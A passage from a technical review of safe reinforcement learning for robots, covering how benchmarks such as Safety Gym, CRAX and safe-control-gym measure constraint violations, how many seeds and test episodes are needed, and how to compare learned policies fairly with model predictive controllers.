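| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed almost all of the excess cost but achieved only about a quarter of PPO's return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. CPO's weaker constraint enforcement surprised the researchers, because an earlier paper had found that it enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods. They attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO's updates, which seem to matter more on these harder tasks.

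PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate of 0.245 looks much worse than its violation score of 0.026 because the cost rate includes cost that the threshold permits. On a task where PPO has a cost of 100 throughout training, a method that stayed exactly at the threshold of 25 from the first episode would have a normalised cost rate of 0.25.

The averages also don't show that PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn the six tasks with Doggo, a four-legged robot. Its normalised return on those tasks was 0.0, although it came close to meeting the limit, with a normalised violation of 0.021.

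These results are now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned the methods by hand, trained each one three times per task, and warned that the scores don't show the best each method could do. But PPO-Lagrangian follows the same pattern in CRAX, where it is usually safe but seldom has the highest reward.

### Learning quickly and violating often

Tomilin and colleagues measured both learning speed and cumulative excess for four methods on the first level of CRAX's eight tasks. Their measure of speed, called reward efficiency, is the average reward over all of training divided by the best final reward of any constrained method on that task. A method that finds a good policy early scores close to 1.

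P3O learned fastest on average, with a reward efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. It also had the highest cumulative excess on every task except Circle and the two tasks where no method ever exceeded the threshold.

On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's average excess per episode was larger than the threshold of 25. Training lasted 500 million steps, and an episode has at most 2,000, so there were at least 250,000 episodes. The total cost was therefore more than 6 million above what the threshold allowed. If each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, that excess equals 26 hours of simulated time over the limit.

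All four methods finished that task under the threshold, but only FOCOPS also stayed under it during training, a difference the final costs don't show. However, FOCOPS barely learned to run and ended with a reward of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. A low cumulative excess, like a low final cost, therefore needs to be read together with the reward.

PPO-PID had a lower excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded the safety limit. The benefit of PPO-PID's steadier penalty is much easier to see during training than in the final scores, where the two methods are similar.

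### How many training runs

Two training runs of the same method can produce quite different policies because the network's starting weights and the robot's exploratory inputs are random. Researchers therefore repeat training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine those random choices.

To find out how many seeds are enough, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight first-level tasks. They calculated how wide the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score would be with fewer seeds. On average, it extended 90 per cent of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Beyond five, the interval narrowed only slowly. With ten seeds, it extended about 5 per cent in each direction on the easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the hardest.

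Suppose a method's average cost over three seeds is 20, with an interval of 40 per cent either side. The interval runs from 12 to 28, so it is unclear from the experiment whether the method meets a threshold of 25.

The sharp early improvement is partly statistical. The usual confidence interval for a mean extends 9.0 standard deviations in each direction with two runs, 2.5 with three and 1.2 with five, because a few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. That estimate can also be too low by chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

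Safety Gym's baselines used three seeds per task. Their averages over 18 tasks are steadier than the result for any single task, which depends on only three seeds.

### Differences between training and testing

A policy's measured cost can change between training and testing even if the policy itself doesn't.

The constraints in CRAX and GUARD use discounted cost, but CRAX's published results don't. Applied literally, a discounted limit allows almost constant violation late in an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is safe for 138 steps and unsafe for the remaining 862 has a discounted cost of just under 25 but an undiscounted cost of 862. Training programs usually don't apply the discounted limit this literally. CRAX's per-step limit, for example, doesn't give early steps more weight than late ones.

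During training, a policy usually draws its actions at random around a mean so that it can explore. In testing, researchers often use the mean itself, which can make the policy look either safer or more dangerous. Suppose a robot has a speed limit of 1 m/s, and its speed in training varies around 0.95 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.05. It breaks the limit at about 16 per cent of steps in training and never in testing. If its average speed is 1.01 m/s instead, it breaks the limit at about 58 per cent of steps in training and at every step in testing.

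It isn't always clear which kind of policy produced a published number. Tomilin and colleagues write in their main text that their final costs are averages over 128 evaluation episodes, but they write in their appendix that the reported costs come from training episodes.

An average cost measured over too few episodes is unreliable when most of the cost comes from rare disasters. Policy 2 from the earlier comparison, for example, has a true average cost of 25, all of it from the 2.5 per cent of episodes that cost 1,000 each. A test of 20 episodes has a 60 per cent chance of containing no disaster and averaging 0, while a single disaster would raise the average to 50. Even with 128 episodes, the standard error is about 14.

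Researchers often save several versions of a policy during training and keep the one that does best in a short test. If they also publish the score from that test, it will tend to overstate the policy's safety, because the chosen version probably did well partly by luck. Yun and colleagues avoided this by using ten episodes to choose each policy and 1,000 others to test it.

### How many clean episodes

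Suppose a policy completes every test episode without a violation. If the true chance of a violation is p per episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent, a researcher needs a test that a policy with p = 0.01 would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

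The test therefore needs 299 clean episodes. If one episode has a violation, it needs 473 episodes in total. Roughly, n clean episodes rule out violation rates above 3/n, unless n is very small.

| Clean episodes | Highest violation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Many published tests are too small to support a claimed violation rate below 1 per cent. The epigraph paper uses 100 test episodes by default, so even a perfect score cannot rule out a violation rate of nearly 3 per cent. The 50 successful trials of Oh and colleagues' four-legged robot cannot rule out a rate of nearly 6 per cent. In one comparison, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests each policy on only five episodes. It repeats these tests throughout training and with five seeds, so the evidence is stronger for the method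 than for any one policy.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to put a range around a percentage that still works when the percentage is close to zero. A 95 per cent Wilson interval is a little stricter than the calculation above because it allows for errors in both directions. Its upper end falls to 1 per cent after 381 episodes without a violation.

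The number of seeds also limits what testing can show. Yun and colleagues' 10,000 clean episodes came from ten trained policies, and they rule out an average violation rate above 0.03 per cent for those ten. For predicting how an eleventh policy would behave, the sample is only ten policies, all clean, so up to 26 per cent of training runs could still produce a policy with some violations. Yun and colleagues also have a proof of safety, which most learned policies lack.

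### Duration and severity

*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reports the share of episodes with any violation but notes that this measure treats brief and sustained violations alike. It therefore also reports the average number of unsafe steps per episode, which is a fair comparison only if the episodes have similar lengths. It also measures how many of a task's safety rules came into play in an episode. A robot that never picks up the cup can't spill it, so the absence of a spill is little evidence that the robot is safe.

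Fan and colleagues also measure the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which can differ between episodes with the same total number of unsafe steps. Suppose two robots each have 60 unsafe steps in an episode, one in a single stretch and the other at 60 separate moments. If a motor burns out after 30 unsafe steps in a row, only the first robot loses its motor.

For severity, the simplest measure is the peak cost. This is hard to compare across constraints with different units, so Fan and colleagues convert each violation to a scale from 0 to 1:

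severity = min(1, amount over the limit/(severe level − limit)).

The researchers set the limit on most contact forces at 200 newtons and the severe level at 400. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, and one of 500 newtons scores 1. Each episode receives the score of its worst violation. The researchers caution that equal scores on different constraints don't mean equal harm, since someone has to choose each severe level.

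These measures were applied to robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Fifteen of the policies completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks, but each broke a safety rule in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes.

The results also show how a narrow measure can mislead. The policy OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of successful but unsafe episodes, at 10.8 per cent, largely because many of its unsafe episodes were also failures, which that measure leaves out. But its average severity was the third worst of 18.

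### Changed masses, noise and disturbances

A policy can pass thousands of test episodes and still fail on a robot that differs slightly from the simulated one. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a thesis on safe-control-gym, therefore treats constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer as three separate measures of safety.

The vertical drone shows how small the difference can be. The simple controller from the first section commands a thrust of 9.8 − 2(z − 1.8) − 2v newtons, and a 1 kg drone hovers at its 1.8 m target, safely below the 2 m ceiling. If the mass is m instead, the drone settles where thrust equals weight:

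9.8 − 2(z − 1.8) = 9.8m, so z = 1.8 + 4.9(1 − m).

A drone that is 5 per cent lighter than expected settles at 2.045 m and violates the constraint at every step from then on. No number of test episodes with the expected mass would reveal this.

Some other changes are just as harmful. A steady updraught of 0.5 newtons raises the drone to 2.05 m, and so does an altimeter that reads 25 cm too low. But random errors in the height reading mostly cancel out. With a standard deviation of 5 cm and 50 readings per second, they move the drone by only about 5 mm. A paper that reports "robustness to noise" may therefore have tested the least harmful of these changes.

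Reporting violations at each level of a disturbance is also more informative than averaging over all levels. If each test episode draws the drone's mass at random between 0.9 and 1.1 kg, the drone settles above the ceiling in about 30 per cent of episodes. Breaking the results down by mass shows that these are exactly the episodes in which the drone's mass is below 0.96 kg. An engineer can use that threshold to decide whether the controller suits a particular drone.

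Readers also need to know whether the policy was exposed to the disturbance during training. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, for example, tested gravity variations beyond those used in training, which is a harder test than repeating the training variations.

Conditions can also change while the robot is working, as when a drone picks up a parcel. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after each change and between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. It also reports the highest rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps. If conditions change every 20,000 steps, and the robot has 200 unsafe steps immediately after each change and none later, its overall violation rate is 1 per cent, but its rate in the first 1,000 steps after a change is 20 per cent.

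## Comparing learned policies with traditional controllers

A learned policy and a model predictive controller can fly the same simulated drone below the same 2 m ceiling, and the simulator counts violations by the same rule for both. The argument for shared benchmarks is that if the robot, task and constraint are identical, any difference in violations must come from the methods and therefore measures a difference in safety. Yuan and colleagues make such comparisons in safe-control-gym, plotting control and reinforcement-learning results on the same axes. Reiter and colleagues list studies that compare model predictive control with reinforcement learning in chemical processing, power systems, building energy, cruise control and greenhouses.

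The argument works only if the methods also had the same information about the constraint, equally good models of the robot, and the same objective, and if they were all built to meet the same requirement and tuned with equal care. These conditions depend on how researchers set up each method, not on the simulator, and small setup choices can reverse a result.

### The safe-control-gym experiments

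Yuan and colleagues used two robots. A cart-pole had to balance its pole, and a planar quadrotor, which can climb, move sideways and tilt, had to follow a circle with a 1 m radius. The methods they compared started with very different knowledge.

| Method | Equations of motion | Constraint | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | Yes | Not used | Nothing |
| Linear MPC | Yes, simplified | Formula | Nothing |
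| Gaussian-process MPC | Yes | Formula | The errors in its model |
| Learned barrier filter | Yes | Formula, through a barrier function | The error in the barrier function's rate of change |
| PPO and SAC | No | Not used | A policy |
| PPO with a safety layer | No | Learned from data | A policy, and how inputs affect the constraint |

The researchers deliberately gave most of the model-based methods a wrong prior model. They say its parameters were overestimated by 150 per cent, which literally means 2.5 times the true values. Brunke and colleagues, in a review that uses the same benchmark, put the mass and moment of inertia at 150 per cent of the true values, or 1.5 times.

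The vertical drone shows the effect of the smaller error. Suppose the controller's model assumes a mass of 1.5 kg, but the drone's actual mass is 1 kg. The model predicts that 15 newtons of thrust will accelerate the drone upwards at 0.2 m/s², but the true acceleration is 5.2 m/s². If the drone starts at rest at 1.5 m, the model predicts a height of 1.525 m after half a second of this thrust, but the drone reaches 2.15 m, which is above the ceiling. The controller measures the true height and replans at every step, but each new plan uses the same wrong mass.

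**Gaussian-process MPC (GP-MPC)** learns the error in its model from flight data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that fits a smooth function to data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is small near the data and large far from it. Here, the function is the missing acceleration, T/3, which is 5 m/s² at 15 newtons. The controller adds the estimated acceleration to its model's prediction and uses the uncertainty to set a margin. If the predicted height has a standard deviation of 3 cm, the 95 per cent interval extends about 6 cm each way, so the plan has to stay below 1.94 m.

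The barrier condition limits the drone's thrust in proportion to its estimated mass, so overestimating the mass by 50 per cent allows 50 per cent too much thrust. The learned barrier filter uses a neural network to learn the gap between the predicted and observed rates at which the drone uses up its safety margin, and corrects the prediction accordingly.

LQR, GP-MPC, PPO and SAC all balanced the pole and flew the quadrotor around the circle. With the wrong model, GP-MPC moved the cart-pole almost exactly as LQR did with the right one. On the quadrotor, though, LQR strayed well off the path because it relies on a linear approximation of the physics. PPO and SAC oscillated slowly about the path.

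GP-MPC needed much less data than PPO and SAC. Before any training, it performed about as well as they did after 1,000 seconds of simulated experience, and it reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. With enough data, both learned policies caught up on the cart-pole, and PPO caught up on the quadrotor. Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's advantage largely to its starting with a reasonable model. The advantage would matter on a real robot, but this simulator generates 1,000 seconds of experience in less than two minutes.

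Violations on the cart-pole followed a similar pattern. GP-MPC and the learned barrier filter needed far fewer training examples than PPO with a safety layer to reduce the share of time spent in violation, but all three ended at a similar level. Plain PPO also improved, though it never matched GP-MPC or the barrier filter. The first three controllers were similarly safe once trained, but comparing only their final levels misses how their safety differed during training.

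In the last experiment, the pole's length differed from the expected one, and the performance of LQR and GP-MPC seemed to degrade less than that of the model-free policies. Training PPO with random pole lengths made it more robust. Another policy, trained against an adversary that disturbed its inputs, performed well with noisy inputs but less well with a different pole.

### The experiments in Brunke and colleagues' review

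In their review, Brunke and colleagues use the same simulator for three demonstrations, which they say are not meant to show that one approach is better than another.

The first is the quadrotor experiment described earlier, in which GP-MPC stayed within a position bound that linear MPC exceeded. The researchers fitted the Gaussian process to 800 recorded pairs of states and inputs, or 80 seconds of flight.

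The second experiment used the cart-pole with a limit on the cart's position, and any violation ended the episode. It compared plain PPO, PPO with a penalty for getting close to the limit, and PPO with a safety layer, over ten random seeds. The two methods that used the constraint performed the task equally well and had substantially fewer violations than plain PPO. PPO with the safety layer had the fewest violations and learned as quickly as PPO with the penalty.

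In one comparison, a predictive safety filter corrected a mediocre PPO policy on the cart-pole. The policy broke the constraints without the filter but stayed within them when it was added. The filter intervened mostly near the constraint boundary.

Brunke and colleagues write that the benchmark allows a fair comparison of how much data the approaches need. Each PPO method used more than nine hours of simulated experience, about 400 times the 80 seconds GP-MPC used. But the 80 seconds came from the quadrotor and the nine hours from the cart-pole, and GP-MPC also had a prior model. The ratio therefore reflects differences in robot and starting knowledge as well as in method. Elsewhere in the review, they list fair comparison of algorithms with different assumptions as an open question.

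### What each method knows about the constraint

MPC starts with the formula z − 2 ≤ 0 and a model that predicts z. PPO with a safety layer has neither, so it has to learn a substitute. In this method, which Dalal and colleagues published in 2018, a neural network first learns from recorded steps how each input changes the constraint function. The prediction is linear in the input:

c(next state) ≈ c(current state) + g(x)·u,

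where g(x) is the network's output for the current state. If a proposed input would make the right-hand side positive, the layer replaces it with the closest input that brings the value down to zero. Suppose a robot is 5 cm inside a limit, so that c is −0.05, and the network estimates that each newton adds 0.01. A command of 15 newtons gives a prediction of 0.10, so the layer reduces the command to 5. The network then stays fixed while PPO trains.

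The layer checks only one step ahead, which is a problem for a robot that needs room to stop. Over a 0.02-second step, a newton of thrust moves the 1 kg drone by only 0.2 mm. If the drone is 10 cm below the ceiling and rising at 3 m/s, it will still be about 4 cm below after the next step, so even a perfect one-step prediction would not trigger a correction. On the following step, the drone will cross the ceiling even at zero thrust.

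A designer can make the layer act earlier by adding a margin, which Brunke and colleagues call a slack variable. At 3 m/s, the drone needs 46 cm to stop. A margin that large would prevent the violation, but it would also keep a slow drone from reaching its target at 1.8 m. This may be partly why the safety layer in their experiment needed careful tuning, especially of the slack.

So when GP-MPC beats PPO with a safety layer, part of its advantage comes from knowing the formula. The information gap is wider still when the learned policy is given nothing about the constraint. *MPCritic* (2025) compares an MPC agent that improves through learning with an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on a task where every state and input variable must stay between −1 and 1. The MPC agent has these limits in its optimisation and plans ten steps ahead, sometimes right along the boundary. The other agent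 only maximises a reward that contains no penalty for crossing them. Its violation count therefore measures how often the reward happens to lead it across the limits, and is only weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning can respect limits it is given.

The two methods may also receive different information about the task. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with a geometric controller, a standard quadrotor design that calculates thrust and rotation from position and angle errors. It found that earlier studies had often given the learned policy a preview of the path ahead, while the geometric controller received only the current target or an incomplete preview. On moving targets, both methods improved when they received the next ten points on the path. Some earlier studies had replaced the preview with a term that accumulates past errors.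 In the paper's tests, this substitute made the geometric controller perform worse than it did with no preview.

The task had no safety constraint, so the study measures only tracking. The finding still applies to constrained tasks, because a controller without information about an upcoming turn will cut the corner, where there may be a hazard.

### Whose model is wrong

In safe-control-gym, GP-MPC used equations of motion with incorrect parameter values. PPO had no such equations, but it trained in the same simulator used for testing, so all its training data came from a robot with the correct mass. Each method had an advantage the other lacked, and the violation counts don't show which advantage helped more.

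For a learned policy, the training simulator serves as the prior model. To show what happens when that model is wrong, Kunapuli and colleagues trained or tuned both methods in a simplified simulator without motor delays and limits, then tested them in a more realistic one. The highest possible score was 15.

| Method | Prepared in the simple simulator | Prepared in the realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|
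| Learned policy | 2.9 | 13.1 |
| Geometric controller | 12.7 | 12.6 |

The difference barely affected the geometric controller, while the learned policy almost completely failed. A comparison that degrades only the engineered controller's model will favour the learned policy, and one that degrades only the training simulator will favour the engineered controller. When the researchers varied the robot's mass, inertia and thrust in testing, the results were much closer. The learned policy scored 13.3 when trained without such variation and 13.6 when trained with variations of the same size.

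Some recent studies give every method the same model. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to replace nonlinear MPC on four simulated systems: a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a robot arm. The network has the same equations, constraints and objective as the controller it replaces. It proposes a sequence of inputs, and a filter accepts the sequence only if the model predicts that it will satisfy every constraint and score at least about as well as a stored backup plan. Otherwise, the system follows the backup plan.

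On episodes that both completed, the network with the filter achieved a control objective that was on average within 0.3 per cent of nonlinear MPC's. If the model is exact and the first backup plan is valid, the constraints hold whatever the network proposes, so a violation count does not measure how safe the network's proposals are. The share of proposals that the robot used is more informative, and it was between 97.2 and 99.1 per cent.

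Researchers can also isolate the value of a model by keeping everything else the same. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model-based predictive safety filter with filters trained by reinforcement learning without a model. Each filter corrects the same controller, an LQR with random noise added to its commands, over 100 episodes per setting. The study records the share of steps that violate constraints and how much each filter changes the commands. The second measure matters because a filter that overrides every command can look very safe.

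### What each method is trying to do

In safe-control-gym, a learned policy's reward can be either the negative of the squared errors that LQR and MPC minimise or the traditional cart-pole reward, which is 1 for every step that the pole stays upright. The choice affects safety even if the constraint is the same. Under the traditional reward, a cart 0.9 m from the centre gets the same reward as one at the centre, so the policy has no incentive to stay away from a limit at 1 m, whereas the squared-error reward falls as the cart drifts towards the limit. If a policy trained with the traditional reward breaks the limit more often than LQR does, the reward may be the cause.

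Even when the formulas match, the objectives may differ in practice, because MPC looks a fixed number of steps ahead while PPO usually discounts a long stream of future rewards. Yuan and colleagues give the difference in objectives as one reason PPO and SAC moved the cart-pole so differently from LQR and GP-MPC.

*Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following* (Sabaa and Emam, 2026) measures how much of the gap between controllers can come from differences in their objectives and information. It compares nonlinear MPC, PPO and two simpler controllers, all using the same vehicle and energy models, on a simulated electric car that had to follow a path and recover energy when braking. PPO originally recovered less energy than MPC. Giving PPO information about the path ahead and including energy in its reward together closed 76 per cent of that gap and reduced its typical sideways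 error from 0.459 to 0.314 m.

The car had a limit on sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s², but Sabaa and Emam made it part of the objective instead of a hard constraint, and reported the acceleration separately. They recorded no failures from 30 starting conditions, which rules out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

### How the requirement picks the winner

PPO-Lagrangian can score higher on reward but worse on safety than hard-constrained MPC even when both work perfectly, because it limits only the average cost per episode. Suppose an episode offers five shortcuts through a hazard. Each adds 2 points of reward and takes 10 steps inside the hazard, at a cost of 1 per step. A robot that avoids them all earns 20 points. With a cost threshold of 25, an ideal Lagrangian policy takes an average of 2.5 shortcuts per episode, earning 25 points and incurring a cost of 25. An MPC controller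 that must stay out of the hazard at every step earns 20 points and incurs no cost.

PPO-Lagrangian wins if the benchmark ranks methods by score and allows an average cost of up to 25, but MPC wins if the benchmark ranks them by violations, with 0 against PPO-Lagrangian's 25. The MPC controller scores lower because its designer allowed no violations, while the Lagrangian policy's designer allowed some. Tomilin and colleagues' tuning runs in CRAX show that real Lagrangian methods behave this way. On the first levels of Goal and Push, PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed close to 25 under almost every setting they tried.

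Lowering the threshold to zero gives the Lagrangian method the right constraint, but the method still often violates it. In Wagner and colleagues' tests with a zero threshold, PPO-Lagrangian completed only 47 per cent of its Point Goal episodes without a violation, and its cost averaged 42. This result applies to zero-violation tasks but not to Lagrangian methods in general, because their penalty can't fall when the threshold is zero. Conversely, an engineer could adapt MPC to allow a cost budget of 25 by adding the remaining budget to its state, as in the budget method described earlier.

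On a navigation task in *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025), a different planner performed best on each of three requirements. The table shows three planners tested on this task.

| Planner | Return | Share of steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Q-SVMPC | −206.6 | 5.49% |
| TD-MPC | −219.4 | 1.17% |
| SVMPC* | −684.5 | 0% |

The ranking of the three planners changes with the collision limit, even though their behaviour stays the same. With no limit, Q-SVMPC is best. If at most 2.5 per cent of steps may be in collision, as under Safety Gym's threshold, TD-MPC is best. If no collision is acceptable, only SVMPC* meets the limit, and its return is far worse.

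The requirement matters most when the task and the constraint conflict. Yuan and colleagues gave the quadrotor a tracking task they call "impossible", in which the path left the permitted region. Suppose the path is a circle with a radius of 1 m and the drone has to stay within 0.8 m of the centre line on either side. Following the path perfectly would put the drone out of bounds for 41 per cent of the circle, so to obey the constraint it has to be up to 20 cm off the path. Judging methods by tracking error alone would therefore favour those that violate the constraint.

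In one test, GP-MPC met the constraints but had some tracking error. Linear MPC violated the constraints, and PPO with a safety layer did poorly at balancing constraint satisfaction with tracking accuracy. Linear MPC had the wrong parameters and no way to correct them. GP-MPC also plans with nonlinear equations, so its advantage over linear MPC may not come only from learning.

When violations are unavoidable, a learned policy can be judged by comparing its violations with those of a traditional controller. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) does this for nuclear reactors that have to follow changes in power demand. It includes 500 demands so abrupt that even nonlinear MPC can't meet them within the safety limits. The study divides each learned controller's violation by that of MPC on the same demands. A count of failures would have given every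 controller the same result, since none could succeed. A standard imitation of MPC scored 1.44, meaning 44 per cent more violation than MPC, and a new method scored about 1.2. With a safety filter, all the learned controllers matched MPC. On demands unlike those in training, the unfiltered controllers' violations were 10 to 24 times as large as those of MPC.

### How much tuning each method received

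Tomilin and colleagues' experiments show how much PPO's clip setting, ε, can matter. This setting limits how far the policy can usefully move in one update. CRAX's default of 0.3 came from an older suite of robot tasks without constraints. The researchers tried lower values on the first level of Point Push, with three seeds for each value. The table gives the reward, with the cost in brackets.

| Method | ε = 0.3 (default) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
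|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 74.7 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 75.3 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 66.7 (25.4) | 82.1 (25.9) |

Changing the value of one setting more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward and hardly changed its cost. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this setting, had a reward of 50.3 in the same set of runs. That is twice PPO-Lagrangian's reward at the defaults, but well below its reward after the change.

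Changing one of FOCOPS's settings also raised its reward on this task, to 71.2, in a separate set of longer runs. The two tuned methods therefore score about 81 and 71, but with only three seeds each and different lengths of training, there is too little evidence to say which is better. CRAX's main results use default settings, so FOCOPS's win on this task partly reflects those settings.

The same problem would affect a comparison with a traditional controller. If an MPC controller added to CRAX earned 60 on Point Push within the threshold, it would beat PPO-Lagrangian at the default setting and lose to it at ε = 0.1. A paper could present either result as a finding about learning and control.

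Reward was much more sensitive to tuning than cost was. This makes sense when the cost threshold of 25 is binding, because a Lagrangian method keeps correcting its cost towards that threshold whether or not it has learned the task well. A poorly tuned method can therefore look as safe as a well-tuned one, and its lower reward is easy to mistake for an effect of the safety constraint.

In quadrotor research, comparisons between learned policies and engineered controllers have usually put the controller at a disadvantage. Kunapuli and colleagues examined four earlier papers that compared learned policies with geometric controllers. In all four, training had optimised the policy for a stated objective, but nobody had optimised the controller for it. Engineers commonly tune such controllers by hand while the drone hovers, then use the same settings for fast flight.

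Kunapuli and colleagues gave PPO and a geometric controller the same reward, the same paths and the same preview. They trained PPO for 200 million steps, which took about 30 minutes, and used an automatic search to tune the geometric controller's eight settings. They tested each method on 1,000 flights with an ordinary quadrotor and 1,000 with one that had a fixed arm.

| Robot | Learned policy | Geometric controller |
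|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 14.2 | 13.4 |
| Quadrotor with arm | 13.6 | 13.8 |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control did better on this reward, but it did so only on the robot with the arm. The more robust finding is that the methods have different strengths. The geometric controller's error shrank to zero over time, while the learned policy kept a small offset but recovered faster from a bad start. The difference became large when the robot had to catch a ball quickly. With 0.79 seconds, a learned policy given the same state information as the geometric controller caught 72 per cent of balls, while the controller caught 30 per cent. With 1.99 seconds, the learned policy caught 94 per cent and the controller 97 per cent.

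These strengths would matter for safety in different situations. A small permanent offset can leave a robot past a limit close to its target, while slow recovery is more dangerous when the robot starts near an obstacle.

It isn't always clear what equal tuning means. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests a learned planner and an MPC planner for a drifting car on three tracks that were new to the policy. It keeps the MPC planner's settings the same on every track to make the comparison fair. Both planners did worse than before, and the learned one did consistently better than MPC. The test shows which planner performs better without adjustment, but not which would perform better on a new track after an engineer has had an afternoon to prepare. Adjusting a few MPC weights may take less work than retraining a policy.

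Comparisons can also hide differences in computing time. The learned planner, including its safety filter, was on average 3.6 times faster than the MPC planner. MPC does its hardest calculations while the robot is moving, whereas a learned policy does them beforehand. Most simulators wait for each answer, so a slow controller is not penalized for the delay. If researchers account for the delay by running the controller less often, it reacts later. Yuan and colleagues ran GP-MPC at a lower frequency to save computing time, and they suspect that this made it more vulnerable to input noise.

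### What a fair comparison should disclose

Methods don't have to be identical in every respect. An engineer may reasonably choose MPC precisely because it can use a formula that PPO can't. But readers need to know about the differences to tell what a violation count measures. For the vertical drone, a disclosure might look like this, with invented figures:

| | MPC | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
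| Constraint | Formula z − 2 ≤ 0 | Cost of 1 at each step above 2 m |
| Preview of the target | Next 20 steps | None |
| Model or training data | Equations with a mass of 1.5 kg | 9 hours in a simulator with the true mass, 1 kg |
| Objective | Squared distance from the target over 20 steps | The same, negated and discounted by 0.99 per step |
| Intended requirement | Below the ceiling at every predicted step | At most 25 violating steps per episode on average |
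| Tuning | By hand, while hovering | 200 automatic trials on the test task |
| Computing time per input | 15 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |

The paper should also state which episodes the comparison includes. Clement and colleagues start their tests only from states in which nonlinear MPC can find a valid plan. This excludes starts that no method could handle, but also any that another method could handle and the MPC solver couldn't. Their comparison of control objectives leaves out episodes that either method failed to complete, so it should appear with the completion rates.

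Suppose in this example that MPC crosses the ceiling in 10 per cent of flights and PPO-Lagrangian in 4 per cent. The wrong mass, PPO's missing preview and MPC's hand tuning could each have affected these rates, which a researcher can check by removing one difference at a time. If MPC's rate falls to 1 per cent with the correct mass, the wrong mass in its model caused most of its violations. An engineer would then choose MPC if the drone can be weighed, but might still prefer the learned policy if it carries parcels of unknown mass.

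## Whether the written constraint captures the danger

A simulator penalises a robot only for the events its designer listed, so a robot can meet its constraint perfectly and still do harm. The simplest case is the vase in the first level of Safety Gym's Goal task, which the robot can hit without penalty. Hitting the pillar in the first Push level also carries no penalty, but it slows the robot down, so the policy has some reason to steer around the pillar unless the quickest route scrapes along its side. At both of these levels, a perfect safety score shows only that the robot stayed out of the hazards. At the second level of each task, hitting these objects is penalised, so a policy could go from a perfect score to a poor one without changing its behaviour.

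In CRAX's Push task, a robot must push a block to a goal. Tomilin and colleagues count only contact between the robot and a hazard as a violation, and the block passes through hazards freely. If the hazards represent puddles and the block is a carton of paper, a robot could get a perfect score and still soak every carton. The same constraint would be adequate for a robot with exposed electronics pushing a plastic crate.

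Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical robotics problems, not as exact simulations. A researcher could even count the robot's contacts with the vase during testing. Since touching the vase never violated the constraint in training, the count would show whether learning to avoid hazards makes a robot more careful around other objects.

### Moving the problem from the reward to the cost function

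The vase illustrates the earlier objection that designers who use constraints still have to state what people want, only in the cost function instead of the reward. Ray and colleagues list two ways hand-written specifications fail. The designer may leave out a harm, as with the vase, or accidentally encourage one, as when the drone gained reward by flying through the ceiling to end a bad episode.

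The first part of their reply, that designers can learn cost functions from human data, is straightforward, but they label the rest as conjecture. They suggest that constraints may make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and may help agents meet those requirements more reliably. They argue that separating what a robot should do from what it must not do narrows the search, and a narrower search usually needs less data. They didn't test either conjecture.

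*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of the conjecture about learning and transfer. For learning from an expert whose task reward is known, it compares inferring a separate cost function with inferring a correction to add to the reward. By its formulas for how many samples are enough, inferring a separate cost function takes more samples by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 10,000, leaving the other terms aside. This counts against the idea that prohibitions are easier to learn, though the formulas are upper bounds and assume a finite number of states and inputs.

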